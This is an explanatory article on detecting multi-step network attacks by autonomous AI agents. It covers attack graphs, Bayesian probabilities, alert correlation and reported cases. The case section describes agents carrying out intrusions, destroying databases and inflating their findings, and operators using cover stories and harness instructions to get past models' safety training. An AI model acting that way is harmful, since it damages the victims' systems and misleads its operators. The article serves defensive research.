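# Detecting multi-step attacks by autonomous AI agents across networked systems

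## Multi-step attacks and the agents that carry them out

Breaking into a computer network usually takes more than one action. An intruder runs a program on a machine that faces the internet, finds a password there, uses it to log in elsewhere, and continues until it can reach something worth stealing or destroying. An *attack step* is one action that gives an intruder something it lacked, such as code execution (the ability to run programs on a machine), a credential (a password, key or access token) or access to another machine. An *attack chain* is a series of attack steps in which earlier steps make later ones possible.

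Multi-step attacks are hard to detect because most of their steps resemble ordinary work, such as a program reading a configuration file or a server logging in to a database. Judging each event alone misses too much, so security researchers have worked for more than two decades on methods that look for connections between events. They developed those methods against human intruders and human-written programs. Since late 2025, companies have reported intrusions in which a language model chose and carried out most of the steps, including the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whether the older methods still work against such intruders is an open question.

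### A small example network

In this example, a company has three servers. The web server W answers requests from anyone on the internet. The file server F and the database D accept connections only from inside the company, and D holds the customer records. An intruder wants to reach D, and five attack steps are relevant to that goal.

| Step | What the intruder gains | Needs | Traces it may leave |
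|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | Code execution on W | nothing beforehand | an odd request in W's web log; the web server program starts an unusual process |
| e2 | A credential stored on W | e1 | a process on W reads the file that holds the credential |
| e3 | Access to D, by logging in with that credential | e2 | a successful login on D, coming from W |
| e4 | Control of F, attacked from W | e1 | a connection from W to F, then a new process on F |
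| e5 | Access to D from F | e4 | a connection from F to D |

Either e3 or e5 achieves the goal, so two chains lead to D: e1, e2, e3 and e1, e4, e5. An intruder who works on both chains at once can also interleave their steps. Step e1 has to come first, e2 has to precede e3, and e4 has to precede e5, so the five steps can occur in six possible orders.

Step e3 shows the difficulty best. W's own software may log in to D thousands of times a day, quite possibly with the same credential the intruder read. Taken alone, the record of e3 is a successful login by the right account from the right machine. It looks suspicious only alongside the records of e1 and e2, which are in different logs on a different server.

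### Sensors, alerts and a shared vocabulary

Everything in the last column of the table is *telemetry*, the records that machines, networks and services produce about what happens on them. A *sensor* is a program that monitors telemetry and can raise an *alert*, a report that something may be an attack step.

Network sensors sit where traffic passes, such as between W and the two inner servers, and record which machine connects to which, when, and with how much data. Encryption hides the content of much of that traffic, so a network sensor would record the connection in e4 but might reveal little about what the intruder did over it. Host sensors run on the machine itself and record processes, file reads and logins, so they can register e2, which never crosses the network. However, somebody has to install one on every machine, and an intruder with full control of a machine can often switch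 its sensor off.

Sensors also differ in how they detect attacks. Signature detection compares telemetry with descriptions of known attacks, such as a telltale string in a web request or the fingerprint of a malicious file. A well-written signature rarely raises a false alarm and shows the analyst exactly what matched, but it misses attacks that nobody has described yet. Anomaly detection compares activity with a statistical model of what is normal and raises an alert when the two differ. It can catch new attacks, but it also raises alerts on legitimate activity that is unusual, such as an administrator trying something new at midnight. On the example network, a signature would probably catch e1 if the flaw on W is a known one, an anomaly detector might flag e4 if W had never connected to F before, and both could miss e3.

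Organisations collect and search their logs and alerts in a *SIEM* (security information and event management) system. The SIEM holds the traces of e1, e2 and e3 in one place, but a person or another program still has to work out that the three belong together.

Analysts describe steps in the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK separates *tactics*, the intruder's aims, from *techniques*, the means of achieving them. In e2 the tactic is credential access and the technique is reading a credential left unprotected in a file. Steps e3 and e4 share a tactic, *lateral movement*, which is going from one compromised machine or account to another inside the same organisation. Their techniques differ, as e3 is a login to a remote service with a valid account, while e4 might exploit a flaw in a service on F. One technique can also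 serve several tactics. For example, an intruder may use a stolen account to get in at the start and to keep access later. ATT&CK does not fix the order of techniques, and two intrusions with identical lists of techniques can have quite different chains.

### Agents, scripts and people with chatbots

An *autonomous agent* is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, in a loop, without a person approving each action. A language model by itself only turns text into text. The *harness*, the software around the model, sends it instructions, a goal, a list of available tools (such as a network scanner or a command line) and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a request to use one of the tools. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop continues until the model signals that it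 has finished or the harness reaches a limit.

A fixed script also acts quickly and without approval, but its author decided in advance what it would do. If e2 turns up no credential on W, the script stops or follows a branch that the author wrote for that case. An agent can respond to the failure by trying e4, although nobody planned for that. A person with a chatbot can adapt just as well, but reads every answer, decides whether to use it and runs the command. Checking who or what chose the next action after a failure, and who or what carried it out, helps to tell the three arrangements apart.

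Real operations often mix human control and autonomy. A harness can pause for human approval at some steps and proceed without it at others, so describing an operation as "autonomous" is not very informative without specifying which decisions people kept.

### The record so far

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the first detailed case, an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group built a harness around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

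Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws and wrote code to exploit them, collected credentials, tested which credential opened which system, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People picked the targets and decided when to go from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials for lateral movement, and what data to take at the end. On the example network, an operator would have approved e1 and e3 and left e2 to the agent. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and human review took two to ten minutes.

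Anthropic based its percentage on tempo, request volumes and activity patterns but did not show the calculation, so the figure is best treated as rough. The peak tempo of several operations per second rules out a person typing, but it would fit a script equally well. The tool calls followed from what earlier ones had found, which points to a model. Anthropic could observe this directly because the requests went through its own service.

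Two details of GTG-1002 matter for detection. First, the harness split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Anthropic therefore faced the same problem as a network defender, because single requests looked harmless and only the sustained activity triggered detection. Second, Claude was often wrong. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Trying a credential that does not work leaves a failed login on the target, which is among the easiest events to log.

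Sysdig, a cloud security company, reported an attack that came closer to a whole chain without approvals. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes a ransomware operation, in which an intruder encrypts a victim's data and demands payment. The intruder, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, got in through an internet-facing server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications on language models. A known flaw let it run code there without logging in. It searched the machine for credentials, probed neighbouring services, and set up a scheduled job that contacted the operator's server every 30 minutes. Then it connected to a separate production database server with administrator rights, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted entire databases. It generated an encryption key, displayed it once and never stored it, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying.

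This nearly matches the chain e1, e2, e3, with the Langflow server as W and the production database as D, but the evidence does not link the credential theft (e2) to the database login (e3). Sysdig did not observe where the database password came from. The agent collected many credentials on the first machine, but nothing in Clark's account shows that this password was among them, and the operator may have supplied it.

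Clark's main evidence that JadePuffer acted autonomously is how it handled failure. At 19:34:24 UTC it created an administrator account on a configuration service that used the database. A login with that account failed 12 seconds later, and after another 12 seconds the agent tested two possible causes at once. At 19:35:07, 31 seconds after the failed login, it sent a 15-line fix that deleted the broken account and rebuilt it by a different method. The login worked 11 seconds later. Clark argues that a human operator would have needed much longer to read the error, find the cause and write the fix.

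That argument rules out a person working alone. A fast operator pasting error messages into a chatbot might just manage one such repair in half a minute. But that is a much less plausible explanation for the whole operation, in which Sysdig counted more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short period and the same kind of repair kept recurring. A fixed script also fits poorly, because the corrections addressed the particular cause of each failure, while a script would normally just retry.

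Clark's other evidence varies in strength. The code contained comments in ordinary language about which databases were worth destroying. These suggest that a model wrote the code but don't show who sent it. The intruder also acted on free text that somebody had planted on the target, which a scanner matching fixed patterns would have ignored. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example from Bitcoin documentation, and Clark leaves open whether a model reproduced it from its training data or the operator controls it. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions, so nobody outside the operation knows how much the operator specified at the start. In a later post, Sysdig reported that the same operator had returned with ransomware aimed at trained AI models.

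For the agent that Symantec captured, by contrast, researchers have the instructions but no record of an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Symantec's Threat Hunter Team ran a *honeypot*, a decoy system with no legitimate users, so any use of it is suspicious. It posed as an unprotected AI service. Intruders look for such services so they can run their own agents at the owner's expense, which is known as LLMjacking. A harness has to send its instructions to whatever model it uses, and in the summer of 2026 one harness sent its full set to Symantec's decoy.

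The instructions, which Symantec published in October, allowed the agent up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools for tasks ranging from scanning the internet to stealing databases and managing networks of hijacked machines. They also presented credential theft as legitimate development work to get past the safety training of commercial models. But the honeypot did not execute any of the tools, so the capture does not show how far the agent would get on a real network.

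Google Threat Intelligence Group made the broadest claim on 16 November 2026, in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Its analysts had found an exposed server on which an intruder kept a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several language models. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), the framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security update, looks for the flaw that the update fixed, drafts an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and runs it. Google said it had not previously seen intruders automate both discovery and exploitation with no human in the loop. The title of its short public statement, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived*, makes a stronger claim.

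On the example network, exploit_agent automates e1. The server also held stolen data and scripts for later steps, such as guessing passwords and exploring internal networks, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person ran those scripts. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that an exploit from the framework had led to any of the thefts. A comment in one configuration file described the whole operation as a pilot.

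Google's other observations concern open-source frameworks built for penetration testing, in which an organisation has testers attack its own systems. Kumari's *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* reports that one intruder used a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October 2026 for reconnaissance and vulnerability scanning across organisations in Asia, work that comes before e1. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, mentions actual intrusion activity using a second framework, CAIRN, with targets in the US aerospace sector. Three days before Google's report, the FBI warned that intruders had been using a third framework, ARTEX, since at least August against banks, government bodies, hospitals and others.

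Some of the press took all this to mean that fully autonomous attacks had arrived, as the title of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* suggests. Google is more cautious in its report. It expects operations to keep becoming more autonomous, "approaching fully agentic intrusions", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks in three to six months. So far, JadePuffer is the closest case in this record to an agent completing an attack chain by itself, and even there the password is unexplained.

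### Whether only speed and scale have changed

Many people who handle such intrusions think agents have changed attacks less than the headlines imply. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Matthews that attackers mostly still go after known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos said much the same about JadePuffer in TechTarget's *First fully agentic ransomware attack sparks readiness concerns*. The agent tried things, failed and tried again, which made the attack "noisy, but fast".

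The cases support them on technique. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Clark found nothing new in any single step of JadePuffer's operation, which relied partly on a flaw from 2021 and on a default key that many administrators never change. Symantec's researchers judged the techniques of the agent they captured equally familiar. If this holds generally, a sensor that detects e1 when a person does it should also detect it when an agent does.

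The noise also helps defenders. Google's analysts wrote that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving recognisable traffic and traces in code, as Help Net Security reports. They expect the stealth to improve. These cases came to light through something conspicuous or careless. GTG-1002 ran its campaign through accounts that the model's maker could inspect, Symantec's agent sent its instructions to a decoy, and the operator of exploit_agent left a server open. A quiet agent would be missing from this record, so these cases can't show how noisy agents are in general.

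An attack's speed alone can make detection less useful. JadePuffer repaired its login in about half a minute, so an analyst who opened the alert ten minutes later would be too late to stop that step. According to TechRadar, one attacker in a wave of attacks on print-management servers in August 2026 went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole Windows domain within minutes. AI was likely used in that campaign, but this is not certain. Wisniewski concluded that round-the-clock monitoring is not enough unless defenders can also respond around the clock.

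The view that only speed and scale have changed is also about techniques and does not address the order of steps. Two intrusions can use the same ATT&CK techniques in different orders, and an agent that chooses each action based on the last result may well follow a new order on every network, or on every attempt at the same one. None of these companies published a comparison of repeated runs by one agent, so the field record does not show how much the order varies. The network still constrains the agent. On the example network, no matter what the agent tries, it needs e1 before anything else and can reach D only by e3 or e5.

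## Attack graphs: mapping the paths open to an intruder

These constraints come from the network and apply to any intruder, so defenders can work them out before an attack begins. An *attack graph* maps the attack steps possible in a given network, along with what each step requires and what the intruder gains from it. Testers once drew these graphs by hand, which *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* calls tedious, error-prone and impractical for large systems. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* describes an early program that drew them and searched for the paths that were most likely to succeed or took the intruder the least effort.

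Attack graphs look well suited to autonomous agents because a defender with a complete map of what could succeed does not need to predict everything an agent will try, which nobody can do. The main question about the method is therefore how complete real maps are.

### Conditions and steps

The clearest kind of attack graph has two types of node. A *condition* is a statement that can be true or false, such as "W can connect to F" or "the intruder can run code on W". A *step* needs certain conditions to be true and makes another one true. Some conditions are true from the start because of how the network is set up, and the rest become true only through a step. One condition is the intruder's goal.

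The five steps on the example network look like this when somebody writes out all their conditions:

| Step | Needs from the network | Needs from earlier steps | Makes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | The internet can reach W; W's web software has a flaw | nothing | The intruder runs code on W |
| e2 | W stores a credential that its web software can read | code on W | The intruder holds the credential |
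| e3 | W can connect to D; D accepts the credential | code on W and the credential | Access to D |
| e4 | W can connect to F; a service on F has a flaw | code on W | Control of F |
| e5 | F can connect to D; D gives F access to the records | control of F | Access to D |

Every step is an AND node, because it needs all of its conditions. Step e3 needs the credential, and it also needs a foothold on W because D refuses connections from outside the company. A condition that steps produce is an OR node, because any one of those steps is enough to produce it. For example, either e3 or e5 can produce "Access to D".

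Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, give an exact definition. In slightly simplified notation, the graph has a set R of steps, a set P of conditions that the network supplies, a set C of conditions that steps produce, and a goal G that belongs to C. Its edges are

E ⊆ (R × (P ∪ C)) ∪ (C × R).

Every edge means "depends on" and runs either from a condition to a step that can produce it or from a step to a condition it needs. Each step is labeled with the general rule it is an instance of, and under that rule the conditions it needs must together imply its result.

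Other attack graphs use different nodes. *SoK* (Agiollo, Lazzeretti and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers that combine attack graphs with intrusion detection, and distinguishes graphs of network states, of flaws, of machines and of attackers' plans.

An *attack tree* also places AND and OR nodes under a single goal, but its branches never rejoin. A tree for "access to D" has one branch for the chain through the credential and another for the chain through F, each with its own copy of e1, whereas both chains share a single e1 in the attack graph. Analysts usually draw trees by hand to think through the threats to one asset, while software usually computes attack graphs from a network's configuration.

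An attack graph also differs from a record of an attack because it shows the steps an intruder could take, not just the ones taken. If an intruder takes e1, e4 and e5, the record contains those three steps, while the graph contains all five until somebody changes the network. The graph also leaves out failed attempts, which may outnumber successes in the logs when an agent tries many things. Defenders can map alerts onto the graph to see which ones could belong to the same attack.

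### Building the graph

MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) present in *MulVAL*, shows what the construction takes. It starts from an inventory:

- Known flaws. A scanner on each machine checks the installed software against published descriptions of flaws, and a public database supplies what each flaw would give an intruder.
- Services. The same scanner lists which programs accept connections, on which port and with which account's rights.
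- Reachability. A list derived from the firewalls and routers specifies which machine can connect to which other machine, and on which ports.
- Accounts and permissions. An administrator enters by hand who has an account where, where the important data is, and who may read or change it.

MulVAL then applies general rules to these facts. The 2005 version had 24 rules. One covers e1 and e4: if a program has a flaw that lets a remote user run code, and the intruder can reach the port it listens on, the intruder can run code on that machine with the program's rights. Under another rule, which covers movement through a network, an intruder who can run code on one machine can reach any other machine that the network lets it connect to. When somebody publishes a new flaw, the scanner adds a fact and the rules stay the same.

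The chaining works in rounds. On the example network, only e1 has all its conditions met at the start, so the first round adds "code on W". That makes e2 and e4 possible, and the second round adds both the credential and control of F. The third round adds access to D, through both e3 and e5. A fourth round adds nothing, so the process stops.

An attack graph usually contains steps that don't help the intruder reach the goal, and searching backwards from the goal removes them. Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik's *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* works through an example with three machines and four general kinds of attack. Applying each kind to every machine or pair of machines gives 30 possible steps. Only eight of these help the intruder reach the goal without being redundant. They form three chains, one of which the network's sensor would miss entirely.

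The first MulVAL test on a real network shows how attack graphs can help administrators decide which flaws to fix. About seven hundred people used the network, and the scanner found four known flaws on its workstations. Only one, in a software library for images, opened a path from the internet to the users' files. The other three were useful only to somebody already logged in, and the administrators trusted everyone who could log in, so they fixed only the library. Fixing the other three would have meant restarting machines that had been running for months.

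### How the graph grows

The most literal way to map an attack is as a series of situations, like positions in a chess game. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues did this in a 2002 paper that Longstaff and Wing (2004) reprint in *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project*. Each node in their graph describes the whole network at one moment: every flaw and connection, the intruder's rights on every machine, and whether an alarm has gone off. They built the graph with a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that violates a given requirement. Their requirement was that the intruder never gets administrator rights on the database machine without setting off an alarm. A standard model checker stops at the first violation, so Sheyner's team modified theirs to return all of them.

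Building the graph took five seconds with two target machines and four kinds of attack. Each state took 91 bits to describe, but only 101 states were reachable. The team then added two machines, four more kinds of attack and some flaws, and the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. Construction now took two hours. The search itself accounted for only five minutes of that, and the team blamed inefficient code for the rest. Better code could have reduced the time, but the number of nodes was a more basic problem.

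Suppose the example network had twenty file servers in place of F, each open to attack from W but not from the other file servers. The intruder could control any combination of them, so a graph of whole states would need a separate node for each of the 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. A graph of conditions and steps would need 60 nodes for the servers, because each server adds one condition, one step like e4 to take it and one step like e5 to get from it to D.

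The smaller graph requires an assumption that Ammann and colleagues stated in 2002 and called *monotonicity*, which means that no attack step ever takes away something the intruder has gained or makes another step impossible. Once a condition becomes true, it stays true, so the program can record it once without tracking which other conditions held at the time. For the larger of Sheyner's two networks, this graph would need at most 229 condition nodes, one for each bit of the state description. With A conditions and S concrete attack steps, marking the whole graph takes on the order of A² × S operations, because there are at most A rounds and each compares every condition with every step. The number of possible states, by contrast, can double with every added condition.

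MulVAL's logic rules depend on the same idea. Ou and colleagues used them in 2006 to generate complete attack graphs and proved that the size of a graph grows at most with the square of the number of machines, N. The rule that applies most often covers movement between two machines. There are N × N ways to choose those machines, and each application of the rule adds one step and a limited number of conditions to the graph.

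The 2006 version of MulVAL, by Ou and colleagues, could analyse much larger networks than earlier tools. In March 2005, Lippmann and Ingols had found no system that had analysed a network of more than 20 machines (*An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs*). MulVAL generated graphs for 1,000 simulated machines, all connected to each other, on one desktop computer, although it nearly ran out of memory. When Ou and colleagues ran Sheyner's tool on 10 machines with five flaws each, it took 15 minutes and produced 10 million edges. The running times are not a fair comparison because they ran Sheyner's tool on a weaker computer, but the number of edges does not depend on the computer.

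A compact graph can contain an enormous number of paths because every OR node multiplies the choices. The first version of MulVAL listed paths one by one, and the list grew exponentially on a real network of 20 machines. Tools that scale keep the shared graph and extract a path only when an analyst asks for one.

### What monotonicity leaves out

Some attack steps remove options the intruder had. An attack on a service can crash it, which prevents further attacks on it, and relaying traffic through a machine can use up its last free port. Ammann and colleagues treat both as monotonic anyway, because an intruder with full control of a machine can usually restart the service and can switch a single port back and forth between two uses. Their laboratory had spent more than a year encoding attacks from penetration-testing courses and had found no case that fitted the assumption less well than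 these two.

Monotonic attack graphs leave out the exception that matters most for detection, which is that defenders who catch an intruder can throw the intruder out. If the company changes the stored password after e2, the condition "the intruder holds a working credential" becomes false. A monotonic graph cannot represent this change, so the defender has to update the facts and generate the graph again. A careless agent could also cause its own loss of access. Many systems lock an account after several failed logins, so an agent that guesses badly could close off e3 for good.

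These errors are at least on the safe side. Ignoring losses makes the intruder look stronger than it is, so the graph may include paths that would fail in practice, but the assumption does not remove any path that would succeed.

Monotonicity means that no step undoes another, so the order of the steps does not affect what the intruder can eventually reach. The six possible orders on the example network would be separate routes through a graph of whole states, but they all use the same five steps in the compact graph. The compact graph therefore covers an agent that changes the order on every run, unless the agent takes a step that nobody entered. However, the graph does not help predict which order the agent will choose.

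### Putting chances on the steps

The plain graph is enough for some decisions. Preventing e1 blocks every chain to D. If the company cannot prevent e1, it has to cut both routes, for example by removing the credential from W and repairing the service on F. In the paper that Longstaff and Wing reprint, Sheyner's team showed that finding the smallest set of steps to prevent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large graph. Faster methods exist, but the set they find may not be the smallest.

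Most companies cannot close every path at once, so they want to know which ones matter most. A *Bayesian attack graph* helps by adding probabilities. Each step is assigned a probability of success if all its conditions hold, and zero otherwise. The probability of any particular combination of outcomes is the product of the probabilities at each node.

Suppose the chances on the example network are 0.6 for e1, 0.8 for e2, 0.9 for e3, 0.3 for e4 and 0.5 for e5, and that the intruder tries everything. Once the intruder is on W, the route through the credential works with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and fails with probability 0.28. The route through F works with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and fails with probability 0.85. The intruder misses D only if both fail. The chance of reaching D is therefore

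0.6 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.85) = 0.457.

Both complete chains need e1, so their probabilities of success can't be combined as if they were independent. The chain through the credential succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.72 = 0.432, and the chain through F with probability 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Assuming independence gives 1 − 0.568 × 0.91 = 0.483, which is too high. It overstates the second chain's value as a backup, because both chains fail whenever e1 fails. This mistake is easy to make with an attack tree, which contains two copies of e1 that look like separate events.

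With the correct formula, a defender can compare repairs. Removing the credential from W lowers the chance of losing D from 0.457 to 0.09, while fixing F lowers it only to 0.432. The difference is useful and would hold even with fairly large errors in the five inputs.

The same probabilities can be used to infer what an intruder has already done. If the company learns that somebody has reached D, the chance that the intruder had read the credential on W rises to about 0.96, assuming the intruder tried both routes even if the first succeeded. If the intruder instead tries F first and turns to the credential only if that fails, the chance that it read the credential drops to about 0.80, although its chance of reaching D is still 0.457. The inference therefore depends on how the intruder chooses between routes, but the chance of reaching D does not, as long as the intruder tries both routes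 if necessary.

Sheyner's team instead assumed that the intruder always takes the action with the best chance of success, and used this assumption to decide where to put sensors. In their small example, a sensor watched the traffic through the firewall, but nothing watched the connection between the two machines inside. They assigned each kind of attack a probability of detection, and acknowledged that these values were arbitrary. The intruder's best plan was to take over the first machine and continue from there. The sensor could detect only the first step, so the intruder stayed undetected with probability 0.2. Adding a sensor between the two machines lowered this to 0.025, while adding one on the database machine lowered it only to 0.16.

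The weak point of all these methods is the lack of a good source for the probabilities. Severity scores for published flaws are easy to get, but they measure how serious a flaw is and are a poor guide to how often a given intruder will succeed with it. Retries make this worse. If the five chances above apply to a single attempt, and an agent makes up to three independent attempts at each step, its chance of reaching D rises from 0.457 to about 0.93. Real retries are not independent, because a credential that is missing on the first attempt will still be missing on the third. But an agent that repairs its own errors, as JadePuffer did, will do better than one that retries blindly. A defender facing agents should probably use the chance that a step eventually succeeds, but nobody has good data on that.

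### Flaws that nobody has reported

An attack graph that a program builds from published flaws can't contain a step that relies on an unpublished flaw, called a *zero-day* because the software's maker has had no days to fix it. If every known flaw on W is fixed, e1 disappears, all five steps disappear with it, and D looks safe on the graph.

One reply is to measure *k-zero-day safety*, the smallest number of different unknown flaws that an intruder would need to reach the goal. With its known flaws fixed, the example network scores 1, because the intruder needs only an unknown flaw in W's web software. Reading the credential and logging in to D require no flaw. If the company also removes the credential, the intruder needs one unknown flaw on W and another on F, so the score rises to 2. But if W and F run the same vulnerable program, the score is still 1, because the same flaw gives access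 to both.

Ou and colleagues included a form of this test in the original version of MulVAL. It assumed a hypothetical flaw in each program in turn, or in each pair of programs, and checked whether the intruder could then reach something forbidden. For 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of software, testing each program alone took 12 seconds and testing every pair took 273 seconds. There are 20 single programs, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the running time rises quickly as more simultaneous flaws are considered, but nobody needs these results in real time.

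The score treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find, although one in a small, rarely examined program may be far easier to find than one in a well-tested web server. It also covers only programs in the inventory. Agents may be making flaws easier to obtain. The flaws that the exploit_agent framework derives from security updates are no longer zero-days, but a company that takes two weeks to install updates is exposed to them during that time. A score of 2 is less reassuring if an intruder can obtain flaws easily, and the score does not measure how easily. The score is best used to compare two designs of the same network.

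### Accounts and permissions

Many intrusions need few software flaws because the intruder logs in with valid credentials. On the example network, e2 and e3 exploit only a badly stored password. MulVAL could represent such a path only if an administrator had entered the right facts by hand. The advice to leave three flaws on the workstations unfixed has the same weakness, because it assumed that only trusted people would log in. It would have been wrong if an intruder had one of their passwords.

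*Identity-path mapping*, which vendors sell as attack path management, puts accounts at the centre of the graph. Its nodes are user accounts, groups, machines and the roles that cloud services assign to programs. An edge means that control of one node gives control of another, for example because an account belongs to a group, a group can reset an administrator's password, or an administrator is logged in on a machine. The software reads most of these facts automatically from the company's directory of accounts. It then searches for paths from ordinary accounts to the few that control everything, and for *choke points*, the nodes that many of those paths share. Removing one outdated permission at a choke point can close many paths at once.

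This reply fixes much of the problem, but it can't cover credentials stored outside the directory. A password in a configuration file, a chat message or an engineer's notes adds no edge to the graph unless somebody scans for it. JadePuffer's unexplained database password may have been one of these. If so, the decisive edge could have been missing from any attack graph the victim had.

Permissions also create too many paths to treat each one as an attack. Administrators need access to do their jobs, so the map will always contain some paths to D that are legitimate work when the right person takes them. A path on the map is a reason to watch the people and machines along it, but it is weak evidence that anyone is attacking.

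### Networks that change by the hour

An attack graph describes the network as it was when the data was collected, so it can miss later changes. Cloud services start and stop machines all day. When a database administrator logs in to F to fix something, a new path from F to D may exist for twenty minutes, because an intruder on F could take over the administrator's session.

Collecting data is now a bigger obstacle to keeping an attack graph current than calculating the graph. In the 2005 tests, MulVAL's reasoning step took 3.85 seconds for 1,000 machines and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. When Ou and colleagues ran their scanner on 33 machines around the world, 29 had answered after 15 minutes. They recommended that each machine report changes to its configuration as they happen, so that the graph can update within seconds. Central records of cloud machines and accounts make data collection easier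 today, but a company still has to combine them with data about the software on each machine, which other tools collect at other times.

Intruders also change the network. JadePuffer created its own administrator account and used it within a minute. A good set of rules covers account creation in general, but if a defender refreshed the graph every hour, that particular account would not appear on it until the attack was over.

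Agiollo and colleagues wrote in 2026 that generating attack graphs is still a key challenge, because the number of possible paths grows very quickly with the number of machines and flaws, and that applying the graphs to changing, mixed networks in real time remains an open problem. Of the 73 papers they reviewed, 46 instead build the graph from alerts. This reduces the dependence on an inventory, but the graph is then only as accurate as the alerts, and it omits paths that no intruder has tried, because those produce no alerts. Most of the papers also combine the graph with sensors once and do not update the arrangement afterwards. Agiollo and colleagues propose a continuous cycle in which alerts correct the graph and the corrected graph improves detection, and they have built a proof of concept.

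Until something like that works at scale, using the graph to rank alerts is safer than using it to filter them. Filtering is common, on the reasoning that an alert that fits no possible path is probably false. Agiollo and colleagues note that work of this kind generally assumes the graph is complete and reliable. If an agent finds a forgotten password and logs in where the graph has no edge, a filter built on that assumption will discard the first alert that could have exposed the agent. With ranking, a missing edge delays the alert's review, but an analyst can still find it.

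## Alert correlation: joining the signals of many sensors

An analyst who opens an alert has to find out whether it is part of a larger attack. *Alert correlation* is the work of deciding which alerts belong to the same attack and how they connect. On the example network, a good correlation program, or correlator, would combine alerts on e1, e2 and e3 into one report of an intruder moving from W to D.

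One reason to correlate alerts is that there are too many to read individually. In *Probabilistic Alert Correlation* (2001), Valdes and Skinner staged an attack on a simulated online shop. Their sensors raised more than 1,000 alerts in about 15 minutes, most of them about permitted file uploads, which made the few that mattered hard to find. Correlation would be useful even if the analyst had time to read every alert, because intrusions are so rare that a single alert is usually weak evidence of one.

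### What a single alert proves

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated how a sensor's false alarm rate affects the share of its alarms that are real. The example is an imaginary site with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day. Intruders attempt two break-ins a day, and each leaves traces in about ten records, so about 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion. A sensor that flags all 20 and wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the rest produces 20 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one record in 1,000, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, and only 2 percent of its alarms are real.

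The share of intrusions that the sensor catches matters much less than its false-alarm rate. If the better sensor catches 70 percent of intrusions instead of all of them, the share of alarms that are real drops from two thirds to 58 percent. People who judge an alarm by the sensor's accuracy and forget how rare intrusions are commit the *base-rate fallacy*. Axelsson doubted that even signature detection could keep false alarms down to one in 100,000 and still catch more than half of all intrusions. He also expected that security staff who see mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms. He had to assume the number of intrusions, but the problem is worse at sites that have fewer. Erbacher (2022) returns to the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and recommends that researchers study false alarms as closely as correct ones.

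Correlation helps because several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong one. The *likelihood ratio* of an alert is how many times more likely the alert is during an attack than at other times. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the odds that an intruder is following the chain e1, e2, e3 on a given day are 1 to 10,000, and that sensors raise an alert on each step. The likelihood ratios in this table are invented, and they are higher than we would expect for alerts on events that look so ordinary.

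| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert on e1 alone | 50 | 50 to 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Alert on e2 alone | 20 | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Alert on e3 alone | 40 | 40 to 10,000 | 0.4% |
| All three, linked and independent | 50 × 20 × 40 = 40,000 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All three, linked, but the alert on e2 only repeats the one on e1 | 50 × 1 × 40 = 2,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

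No analyst would get up at night for any of the first three. The linked alerts deserve an immediate response.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each alert adds new information. Suppose the web software on W updates itself every week. The update starts an unusual process, which sets off the alert on e1, and then rereads all its configuration files, which sets off the alert on e2. Once the first alert has arrived, the second is about as likely during an update as during an attack, so its ratio is close to 1, as in the last row. Many real cases lie in between. If the second alert has a ratio of 5, for example, the total is 10,000 and the probability of an attack is 50 percent. A correlator that multiplies without checking for common causes will therefore greatly overestimate the probability of an attack, and the error grows with every sensor the company adds.

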